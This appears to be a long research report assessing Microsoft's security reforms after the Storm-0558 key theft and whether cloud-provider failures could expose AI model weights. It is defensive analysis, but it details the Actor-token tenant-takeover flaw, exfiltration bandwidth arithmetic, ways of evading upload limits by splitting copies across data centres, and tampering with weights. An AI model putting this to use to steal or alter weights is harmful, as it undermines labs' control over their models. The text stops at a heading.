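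Microsoft began its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Its *Security above all else* (2024), published a month after the board's report, added promises that closely matched the board's technical findings. The company would keep its signing keys in protected hardware, replace them quickly and automatically, and divide them more finely so that each one covered less. All its applications would use standard identity libraries, and all identity tokens would get "stateful and durable validation".

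Microsoft quickly changed how it handles signing keys. By September 2024, according to TechTarget, it was using hardware security modules to generate, store and automatically rotate the keys for its consumer and enterprise identity systems, in both its public cloud and its US government cloud. In April 2025, Microsoft said it had also moved the consumer signing service, whose key Storm-0558 stole, to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory.

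| Failing in 2023 | What Microsoft has since reported | What a customer would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stopped replacing consumer keys | Automatic rotation in both identity systems (September 2024) | How often keys change, and how soon services reject old ones |
| A key probably left its secure environment | Keys in hardware modules (September 2024), consumer signing service on confidential machines (April 2025) | Who can ask the hardware for a signature |
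| Services checked tokens with different code | One standard library checks 73% of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications (September 2024), then about 90% (April 2025) | Which services make up the rest |
| Staff left security to specialists, in the company president's view | Security counts in every employee's performance review (April 2025) | Whether anyone has lost pay or promotion over it |

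The 90% figure, which Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) also reported, measures the share of tokens that go through the standard library, which is different from the stateful validation Microsoft promised. The remaining 10% could also matter a great deal, because a single service that omits a check can expose every tenant, as Exchange Online did in 2023.

Microsoft counted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time on the programme for 11 months, according to Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) reports that its engineers' sentiment about security has risen nine points since February 2024, which is hard to interpret without knowing the questions they answered.

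The reforms also tied part of senior executives' bonuses to security. Microsoft disclosed in its 2024 proxy statement that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the company's security record. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, most of it in shares, so the cut was worth about 7% of the total. This was a real but small cost to him, and it came after a very public scandal. Ordinary managers would learn more from seeing a colleague rewarded for delaying a product to fix a flaw.

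Overall progress has slowed since the early work on keys. In April 2025, Microsoft rated five of its 28 objectives as nearly complete and 11 as well advanced. In November, it rated five as nearly complete and 12 as well advanced. By July 2026, it counted three as met, three as nearly complete and 12 as well advanced. The number that were at least nearly complete rose from five to six in 15 months. Microsoft probably finished the easiest objectives first, and it may never fully finish some of the others, such as finding every forgotten system in a company of its size.

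The July 2026 figures are mostly about access and old systems. Microsoft reported that phishing-resistant sign-in methods protected 99.97% of its user-device pairs and that it had shut down 1.4 million unused applications. It had also added more than 100 detections for suspicious activity during the year, bringing the total above 350. All of this is relevant to how Storm-0558 got into the corporate network in 2021, through a token captured from an engineer's device. But phishing-resistant sign-in doesn't stop someone who steals a token after the user has signed in, so it would not by itself have kept the group out.

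### How much outsiders have confirmed

Microsoft sets the programme's objectives, measures its own progress and decides when it has met them. The best-placed outsider to have commented is Rob Joyce, who sat on the review board and had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. On 6 April 2024, Joyce posted that he had seen "significant effort by Microsoft to eliminate tech debt", meaning old systems that a company has put off replacing. His praise deserves some weight because he had heard the evidence against Microsoft and endorsed a harsh report on it. But he was describing effort, and he wrote four days after the report came out, before most of the programme's results.

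Outsiders can check one of the main claims because Microsoft's lists of public keys are open to anyone. In 2023, Wiz used old copies of these lists to show that the stolen key had been in use for more than seven years. A lab could save the current lists every day to see how long each key stays on them. But the lab cannot see from outside whether the matching private keys are in hardware modules, or whether an employee can get around the modules.

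A lab could also ask Microsoft what share of its tokens now get stateful validation. A stateful check rejects a forged token even if the signature is valid, so that share would be a better measure of the danger of another stolen key than most of the numbers in the progress reports.

### The Actor-token flaw

The closest parallel to the 2023 failure appeared in July 2025, when the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to take over almost any organisation's tenant in Entra ID, Microsoft's enterprise identity system. He described the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-55241, in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

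It involved Actor tokens, credentials that Microsoft's services present to each other when one acts for a user. For example, Exchange might use one to look someone up in a customer's directory. Microsoft's identity system signs the Actor token, and Exchange then places it inside a second, unsigned token that names the user and the tenant. Anyone with a genuine Actor token could therefore write the second token to name any user they liked.

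Mollema obtained a genuine Actor token in his own test tenant. He wrote a second token that named a different tenant, and sent both to Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID. He expected a refusal because the tenants did not match, but he got an error that the user did not exist in the other tenant, which meant that the interface had accepted his token. Once he supplied the internal number of a real user there, it returned the data he asked for.

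An attacker could have guessed a user's number in minutes to hours, because Microsoft assigned the numbers in sequence. Tenants also store the numbers of their guests from other organisations, so each tenant an attacker entered would have supplied the numbers needed to enter several more. With one user's number, the attacker could have looked up a Global Administrator and written a new token in that person's name. Global Administrators control the whole tenant and can give themselves rights over its machines and storage in Azure.

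In both cases, a Microsoft service accepted a properly signed token without checking that the token was valid for the account being accessed. In 2023 Exchange Online did not check that the token's issuer matched the signing key's, and in 2025 Azure AD Graph did not check that the token came from the tenant being accessed. As in 2023, victims of the 2025 flaw would have lacked the logs they needed. Microsoft's systems did not log the issuing of Actor tokens or the reading of a tenant's directory through Azure AD Graph, though they usually logged changes to the directory.

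This time, an attacker did not need to steal a key. The Actor token was genuine, so hardware modules and frequent key rotation would have made no difference, and checking the token against a database of issued tokens would have shown that Microsoft had issued it. Microsoft's best-documented reforms since 2023 protect against key theft, so they did not address this flaw. Separate keys may have helped, though. Mollema thought that an attacker in the public cloud probably could not have reached the national clouds, which sign tokens with their own keys.

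The flaw shows that at least one serious gap in token validation survived for more than a year after the board's report. It is weaker evidence about whether Microsoft was still making such mistakes, because both the tokens and the interface came from older designs. Microsoft could have changed and still been working through a long list of old systems. According to Mollema, Microsoft wrote that same month about removing these insecure practices but did not disclose how many services still used the tokens.

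Microsoft handled Mollema's report well. It had a fix in place worldwide three days after he contacted it, looked for similar flaws elsewhere and blocked customers' applications from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface. It also gave the flaw a public catalogue number, as the board had recommended for cloud flaws that customers do not have to fix. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers could check for suspicious changes but could not tell whether someone had only read their directory.

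### SharePoint and the engineers in China

Also in July 2025, hackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organisations use to store and share files. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups based in China, two of them working for the state. An earlier patch had not fully fixed the flaws, and Microsoft had to issue emergency updates. The hackers stole cryptographic keys that could let them back into an updated server unless its owner also replaced the keys.

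The stolen keys resemble the one in Storm-0558, but each belonged to a single customer's server, and the attacks did not affect SharePoint in Microsoft's own cloud. The attacks are therefore evidence about how well Microsoft writes and repairs software that others run, but little evidence about how it protects tenants in its cloud. Incomplete patches are common, so this one would be weak evidence of a poor culture even if it had happened in Microsoft's cloud.

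ProPublica's report that month on Microsoft's work for the Defense Department bears more directly on culture. For nearly a decade, Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the arrangement followed government rules. Within days of the story, it stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and Congress banned the practice in the defence law that President Trump signed that December.

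The escort system was a deliberate arrangement that lasted for years, much more like the halt in key rotation than the missing issuer check. It continued for 15 months after the board told Microsoft to put security first, and ended only when reporters exposed it. ProPublica did not report that any engineer misused this access, but a lab worried about a provider's staff should still give the case some weight, because the Storm-0558 intrusion provides hardly any evidence on that risk.

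### The record in 2026

*Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hackers exploited another flaw in Entra ID in 2026. The flaw, which Microsoft patched in August, allowed remote code execution, so attackers could run their own software on the affected system. *Microsoft Patches Entra ID RCE Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that attackers needed neither a valid sign-in nor any action by a user.

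The severity of this incident depends on which part of Entra ID ran the attackers' software and what that part could access. Hardware modules should prevent an intruder from copying a signing key, but an intruder on a machine that is allowed to request signatures might not need a copy.

In November, hackers used a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a tool for monitoring the link between a company's own sign-in servers and Microsoft's cloud. They read technical details about customers' tenants and administrators' email addresses, which increased the risk of phishing (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers on 19 November, without customers having to act (Reyes, 2026, *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata*). This information is far less sensitive than the contents of mailboxes. For a lab, the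 main harm would be that attackers learn whose accounts are most worth attacking.

Both cases show that attackers still get into systems next to the one that failed in 2023. They do not show that Microsoft's culture is unchanged, because a company that serves so many organisations will have some flaws exploited every year however careful it is. It would help to know how long these flaws had existed and whether Microsoft was the first to notice the hackers.

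On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day. The failure was not an attack, but it may turn out to be a better test of priorities. According to the company's preliminary explanation, summarised in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), a July repair to its gateway servers had introduced a hidden defect, which combined with a surge in traffic while nearly 14% of capacity was offline for another reason. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Load tests had missed the defect partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware.

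Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after the 2021 outage, and it now has a similar reason to slow down changes that could disrupt service. Senator Mark Warner blamed a recent wave of failures, which also affected air traffic control and banks, on a rush to patch flaws that AI is exposing. If he is right, the pressure to choose between security and reliable service is greater than in 2021. Steady key rotation through 2027 would be good evidence that Microsoft now makes this choice differently, and outsiders could see it in the public key lists.

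### Forging a signature without stealing a key

Everything Microsoft has done to protect its keys guards against theft, but an attacker who can break the mathematics behind a signature doesn't need to steal a key. For example, the tiny RSA key n = 33 and e = 3 is easy to break because 33 is clearly 3 × 11. The private key d is the number for which 3 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so d = 7. RSA-2048, a widely used version, has an n of 617 digits and is safe only as long as nobody can find its two factors.

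Someone who could calculate the private key would need only the public key, which the provider gives to everyone. Storing the private key in hardware would then be useless, and rotating it would help only if the calculation took longer than the key's lifetime. Stateful tokens would still work.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

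The companies did not name the algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse expected exploiting it to remain beyond ordinary criminals, in "the domain of national security". This is less comforting to an AI lab than to a bank customer, because labs worry most about state hackers.

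The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had encouraged rumours that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, and that experts were sceptical. The Financial Times then reported that research by OpenAI and Anthropic did not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). This matters because Microsoft's identity system was still signing tokens with RSA when Mollema examined them in 2025. As far as anyone has disclosed, an attacker still has to steal a key to forge one, or find a service that doesn't check tokens properly.

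The news does make the provider's timetable more important. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. In July 2026, before the announcement, Microsoft was aiming to convert its critical products and services by 2029. Unless Microsoft speeds up, a lab that has finished its own move could still depend for up to two years on a host that signs tokens with the older methods.

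Delay in replacing a vulnerable method is riskier for encryption than for signatures. A forged signature works only while services accept the old method, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once that becomes possible. That traffic could include model weights that a lab sends between data centres under a vulnerable form of encryption.

### What became of the recommendations to government

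The board's seventh recommendation was that CISA publish yearly assessments of the major cloud providers, but none is publicly known. The nearest equivalent is the expert meeting that CISA's Romans described, but Romans did not compare individual providers. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) observed in November that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 and that the White House had no National Cyber Director.

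In recommendations 21 to 24, the board wanted the government to update FedRAMP, its cloud approval scheme, and the standards behind it. The board also wanted the government to be able to order a special review of an approved service after an especially serious incident, and it wanted NIST, the standards agency, to take account of what such incidents had revealed.

In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which called for guidelines on how cloud providers manage access tokens and signing keys, and for new FedRAMP requirements based on those guidelines. NIST finished its guidance on tokens in September 2026. The guidance addresses the weaknesses that Storm-0558 exploited, but KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) described the draft as voluntary. A provider could follow all, some or none of it, and a customer might not know which. FedRAMP requirements would be stronger, because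 a provider has to meet them to sell to federal agencies.

FedRAMP has meanwhile been changing for other reasons. In March 2025, the agency that runs it began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Software can check every day that a provider has rotated its keys, which an annual audit cannot. But it would have more trouble finding a missing comparison in an old interface unless someone had thought to test for it. In a special review, reviewers could look for such problems and ask why managers had left them alone.

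### Who could reach such a verdict now

No public body currently does the board's job. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone networks. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, but Congress never passed it. The board therefore still depended on an executive order, and DHS could dismiss its members by memo.

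Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy secretary of homeland security, told senators in February 2025 that the department would bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Four Democratic senators urged the department to do so in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Hanson reported in November 2026 that the department had still not announced any new members.

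Some of the delay reflects disagreement about how the board should work. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for a review of the board's structure before any revival because he saw no way to hold members accountable for conflicts of interest. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had raised a similar complaint about competitors. Supporters also wanted changes. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, called the board vital but thought the administration could improve on the board's original design.

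Two bills would create a successor to the old board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board of five full members, with no more than three from one party. The president would appoint them and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that the new board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. These provisions would address two weaknesses of the old board, which depended on companies' cooperation and had no full-time staff.

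Markey's board would focus on attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. Human hackers with a stolen signing key might fall outside that focus, even if they took a lab's weights. The board could also investigate widespread weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might be read to include the clouds that labs rent.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the other bill, the bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act, on 17 November 2026. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents. This remit seems a better fit for another case like Storm-0558, but the board would depend on CISA, which has struggled to fill its own top job. Both bills are in committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

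A separate House bill on AI would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security measures that protect AI model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit could cover both the labs and their cloud providers, and could begin before a theft occurs.

Until one of these bills passes, those able to judge Microsoft's security each have only part of the evidence. Researchers such as Mollema can find a flaw but cannot question the managers who left it there. Large customers can ask about those decisions in private but will probably have to keep the answers confidential. Microsoft can investigate itself, as it did after the November outage, but it did not correct its September 2023 account of the key theft until March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

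## Whether a failure like this could reach model weights

The Cyber Safety Review Board documented that Storm-0558 took email, but no public evidence suggests that the group took or looked for AI model weights. A lab that treats the 2023 intrusion as a warning about its weights is making an inference, and several parts of that inference could be wrong.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of 38 ways to steal a trained model, cites the Storm-0558 intrusion as an example of an attack on the services and equipment that an organisation uses. But the study counted an attack as successful if it brought a thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to steal them. The example shows that hackers do reach customers through their providers, but not that the key used in Storm-0558 would have given access to stored weights.

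The inference from stolen email to stolen weights rests on four premises:

1. The provider's identity system guards the weights.
2. Anyone who defeats that system can read the stored weights, or get the keys that encrypt them.
3. The weights are unencrypted somewhere the provider controls, such as the memory of the chips that run the model.
4. Copying the weights out would go unnoticed.

A thief can steal model weights from either storage or the memory of a running machine if they are readable there. A lab therefore has to protect them in both places, even if it encrypts its stored weights perfectly.

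### Who controls access to the weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) states that the company built the environments where it develops and protects frontier models on Azure, with Entra ID as the foundation for identity. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI used Entra ID to detect unusual behaviour. An attacker who defeated Entra ID might therefore have bypassed both the access controls and one of the systems for detecting intruders. OpenAI has since spread its computing over several clouds, and its arrangements may have changed.

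Nobody has shown publicly that the key Storm-0558 stole could open a customer's storage in Azure. The Actor-token flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025 is better evidence that a failure like this could reach model weights, because it could have given an attacker control of a tenant's machines and storage.

A forged token would not open the storage that holds the weights if that storage accepted only credentials that the provider's identity system cannot create. Having a separate company check employees' sign-ins is not enough, because the cloud usually accepts that company's confirmation and then issues its own token for storage. Someone who can forge the cloud's tokens can skip the outside company, just as Storm-0558 skipped passwords and phone codes. Hackers can also break into the outside company. RAND's examples include a 2022 breach of Okta, an identity provider, that gave the Lapsus$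 gang access to 366 companies.

A thief may be able to steal weights without defeating any identity system. Cloud providers often run software in containers, sealed-off packages that let several programs share one machine. In July 2025, researchers at Wiz found a flaw in a popular Nvidia tool that let a program escape from its container. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, an Atlantic Council brief by Sara Ann Brackett (2026), notes that such flaws affect customers whichever cloud they use. A lab can reduce this risk by refusing to share machines with other organisations, but a better identity system would not reduce it.

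### Encrypted storage and its keys

Cloud providers routinely encrypt the files they store, but this mainly protects against someone who steals a disk. When a program with a valid token requests a file of weights, the storage service gets the key from the provider's key service, decrypts the file and sends the contents. It will do the same for a forged token that passes validation, provided the token names a user who is allowed to read the file.

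A genuine token can expose data just as a forged one can if it grants too much access. RAND cites a 2023 case in which an Azure access token covered more data than Microsoft intended, exposing 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

Labs try to limit what any one user can open. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. This is a strong defence against a thief who has one employee's password, but how well it would work against an attacker who can forge tokens depends on what the approval system accepts as proof of identity. If it accepts tokens from the compromised identity system, the attacker could pose as both the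 employee and the approver without needing either person's security key.

The premise about readable storage fails if the lab holds the encryption keys itself, on hardware outside the provider's control, because a thief who copied the file could not decrypt it. The term "customer-managed keys" can be misleading. The customer usually sets the rules for the key, but the key stays in the provider's hardware, and the provider's identity system still verifies who is requesting it.

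Even a lab that holds its own keys must send one to a rented machine each time it starts the model there. If the machine proves its identity with a credential from the provider, anyone who can forge that credential could also request the key. The lab needs some other proof that the key is going to the right machine, running the right software.

RAND was also particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which gives a few people every relevant encryption key for emergencies or legal compliance. Some of these people work in legal departments and know little about security. A thief who can pose as one of them can use the keys instead of attacking the encryption.

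### Weights in memory

An ordinary AI chip cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so it holds them unencrypted in memory while the model runs. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program read data, possibly including weights, that other programs had left in a graphics chip's memory.

Reading the memory of the lab's chips would take more access than Storm-0558 demonstrated in 2023, when it opened mailboxes. The group would have had to run software on the lab's machines or control the provider's software underneath them. A forged administrator's token could be enough, since administrators can usually run commands on their tenant's machines.

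A large model's weights also don't fit on one chip. A one-terabyte model needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so the thief would have to collect pieces from all of them. This is probably only a nuisance, because the chips that run one copy of a model sit close together and constantly exchange data.

OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the graphics chip. An intruder in the storage system or the host computer would then be unable to read them. This keeps the weights from the provider completely only if the provider also cannot read the chip's memory. Confidential computing is meant to ensure this, though it has weaknesses against someone with physical access to the machine.

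### Moving a terabyte

An intruder with several weeks of access would need only a low data rate to copy a frontier model, which weakens the common objection that such models are too large to copy over a network without being caught. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Copying the model in six weeks would take a steady rate of about 2.2 megabits per second, roughly half of what streaming a high-definition film at home uses.

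A thief might have less time, since the State Department noticed the intrusion 31 days after the first known access. Copying the weights in that time would take about 3 megabits per second. The model might also be larger. In a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a reader estimates that frontier models are between 1 and 10 terabytes, and notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Copying ten terabytes in six weeks would take 22 megabits per second, which is within the capacity of many home connections.

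But the thief may not need the full file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes only four bits. Storing a trillion weights that way halves the file to 500 gigabytes and the rate to 1.1 megabits per second.

These figures show that a slow theft is possible, but not that it would go unnoticed. The 2023 intrusion is poor evidence on that point, because the hackers took relatively little data. If the 60,000 State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they came to about 6 gigabytes. The hackers also took them through an email service that routinely sends data around the world. A machine that stores weights should normally send data to only a few known places, so a steady flow to a new address would stand out much more if someone were monitoring the traffic.

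Detecting a theft is useful only if someone can stop it in time. Microsoft blocked forged tokens in webmail eleven days after the State Department first contacted it. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is modest for a data centre, a thief could copy a terabyte in about two hours and 13 minutes. A lab can respond faster or limit the speed of copying.

### Limits on outgoing data

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes slowing thieves down by limiting how much data can leave. If the only connection out of a group of chips can carry 100 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte through it takes at least ten days, even if the thief controls every chip. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) explains that such limits need to measure only the amount and rate of data, not its contents. This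 makes them much simpler than a system that has to recognise stolen weights, which a thief could disguise.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments where it keeps its weights. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. The company described this control as more experimental than its others. Setting the limits had already had a side benefit, since Anthropic had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. The company also called the limits a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

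Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they would delay a thief. A low limit is difficult mainly because a model's answers have to reach its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI's models produce about a terabyte of text a day. If the model is also about a terabyte, a limit high enough to let that text out would let a thief take the whole model in about a day.

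A thief who used the entire daily data limit would cut off every customer and would probably be noticed, so a cautious thief would use only the spare capacity. If the limit is 1.2 terabytes a day and customers use 1 terabyte, the thief can take 0.2 terabytes a day and needs five days to copy 1 terabyte of weights. Setting the limit closer to normal traffic makes the theft take longer, but it also means that busy days will interrupt the service more often.

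The post proposes compressing the text before it leaves. Ordinary text compresses well and weights hardly compress at all, so this would shrink the customers' traffic without helping the thief much. If compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the lab could lower the limit by the same factor, and a theft that would have taken one day would take ten.

RAND suggested far stricter limits, set as a share of the weights' size. At the third of its five security levels, a lab might limit researchers who run their own code on the weights to taking out a combined total of less than 1% of that size in a year. At the fourth level, it might limit all continuous connections to a combined 5%. RAND also advised labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full file, because compact versions work well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous.

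| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights' size a year | 100 years | 10 years |

A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day sends 365 terabytes a year, 7,300 times what the 5% limit allows for a one-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Each side may have been right about different machines. A lab can hold its storage and research systems to a few gigabytes a month because little data needs to leave them, but the machines that serve the public need a limit thousands of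 times higher.

A lab could also divide its public service among several data centres and put a tighter cap on the data leaving each one. If ten centres were each capped at 100 gigabytes a day, a thief in one of them would need ten days to copy a one-terabyte model. But a thief who controlled all ten could copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one day. An intruder in a provider's control plane might control all ten, so dividing the traffic helps least against the kind of attack that Storm-0558 suggests.

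A limit that holds after a break-in at the lab will also hold after a break-in at the provider only if the provider cannot lift it. If the provider's software enforces the limit, an intruder who controls that software could raise it. The intruder might also copy the lab's storage to another part of the same cloud without crossing the connection the lab measures. RAND wanted hardware to enforce the limit at its fourth level, for example through cables that cannot carry more data, but a lab that rents its machines would need the provider's help to install them.

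### How email differs from weights

Once a provider revokes a stolen key, the thief cannot use it to read later messages, so early detection protects a great deal of email. Model weights are already complete when a theft begins, so detection helps only before the copying finishes, and stopping it halfway may be too late. RAND doubted that 1% of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, but thought that 25% might provide dangerous capabilities in some models, because many models consist partly of separate components that are not all used for every question.

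Weights are easier to guard than email in other respects. An organisation's mail is spread over thousands of accounts that people open from phones and laptops, so unusual access is hard to spot. A lab can keep its weights in a few places that only a few programs read. RAND recommended that no employee be able to make an extra copy alone, and that at its fourth security level any access outside a short list of known patterns trigger an alert. It also suggested planting a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a reason to open, although many experts doubted that such traps work.

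These advantages depend on how carefully the lab manages copies of its weights. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and RAND warned that a lab may forget about leftover copies or guard them poorly. The lab also has to watch any copies kept on researchers' laptops or spread across several hosts.

An exact repeat of the 2023 intrusion could badly hurt a lab even if its weights were safe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. Much of this is in code, documents and messages, and stealing it takes far too little data for any bandwidth limit to catch. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on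 techniques needs about eight times as much computing to match its rivals, and stealing a few hundred well-chosen emails might close much of that gap.

Besides stealing weights, an intruder who can write to a lab's storage could alter them, or the software that runs them, so that the model misbehaves in situations the intruder has chosen. Limits on outgoing data would miss this tampering because nothing large has to leave. A better defence is to record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, keep it where the provider cannot change it, and compare every copy with it before use. A lab that discovers tampering can restore a clean copy, so tampering is easier to reverse than theft, but the lab may have relied on the altered model for months by then. RAND's study left tampering out of its scope.

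### What RAND concluded about rented machines

RAND did not advise labs to avoid the cloud. At its two lowest security levels, which are meant to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals, it thought organisations gained protection simply by using established providers. At the third level, it wanted labs to use machines shared with no other organisation and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. It gave Amazon's separate cloud for government work as an example.

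The fourth level focuses on state hackers, so it is the natural comparison for Storm-0558. RAND wanted weights at this level kept physically separate from the outside world, in at least a room of their own, with specialised hardware handling every connection. It suspected that standard cloud services could not provide this, though a more tailored service might.

RAND's study also described attackers who obtain a secret that undermines a whole system of trust, even when the secret does not belong to the victim. The stolen Microsoft key closely fits this description, since no customer ever held it. RAND thought that probably only very well-resourced attackers could obtain such a secret. One precedent it cited was a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites' identities. The hackers created false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands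 of Iranians.

These judgements date from 2024, and the doubt about standard cloud services has probably weakened since, because labs now sign contracts for gigawatts of capacity and a customer that large can get its own building. The provider may still run that building with the same control plane it uses elsewhere.

Later work gives more reasons to look beyond any one provider's identity system. The Atlantic Council brief argued in March 2026 that a lab's weights are only as secure as the weakest component of the infrastructure around them. Clouds that companies built independently can have similar flaws because they use the same open-source software or similar designs. Nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud exists in the others. Brackett also worried that labs short of chips might accept weaker security to get them sooner, and that newer AI clouds might lack the hyperscalers'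 experience.

The brief concluded that the organisations building the most important AI systems cannot demand transparency about the infrastructure they rely on. That may understate the largest labs' bargaining power. A customer that has promised to pay a cloud provider more than $100 billion should be able to ask who can read its storage, who can lift its bandwidth limits and how quickly it would hear about a break-in.

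## Whether labs' security promises cover their cloud providers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk dating from September 2023, lists the kinds of thieves the company aims to keep away from its model weights. In November 2025, a public dispute began over whether the list included the companies that host Anthropic's models. If Anthropic's security promise covers only attacks on the lab itself, it offers no protection against a failure like Microsoft's in 2023.

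### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model later that month.

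The security standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic (for example, through a novel chain of attacks or a compromised insider) and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing.

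A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, meaning those who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The term does not imply any special skill.

The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought these people were more likely to get one by jailbreaking a model (talking it out of its safeguards) than by stealing one. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

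The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so moving the weights to a cloud provider did not exempt Anthropic from the standard. But Anthropic committed to publishing only summaries of its safeguards reports, so outsiders could not check how it applied the standard at a particular host.

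### Habryka's argument

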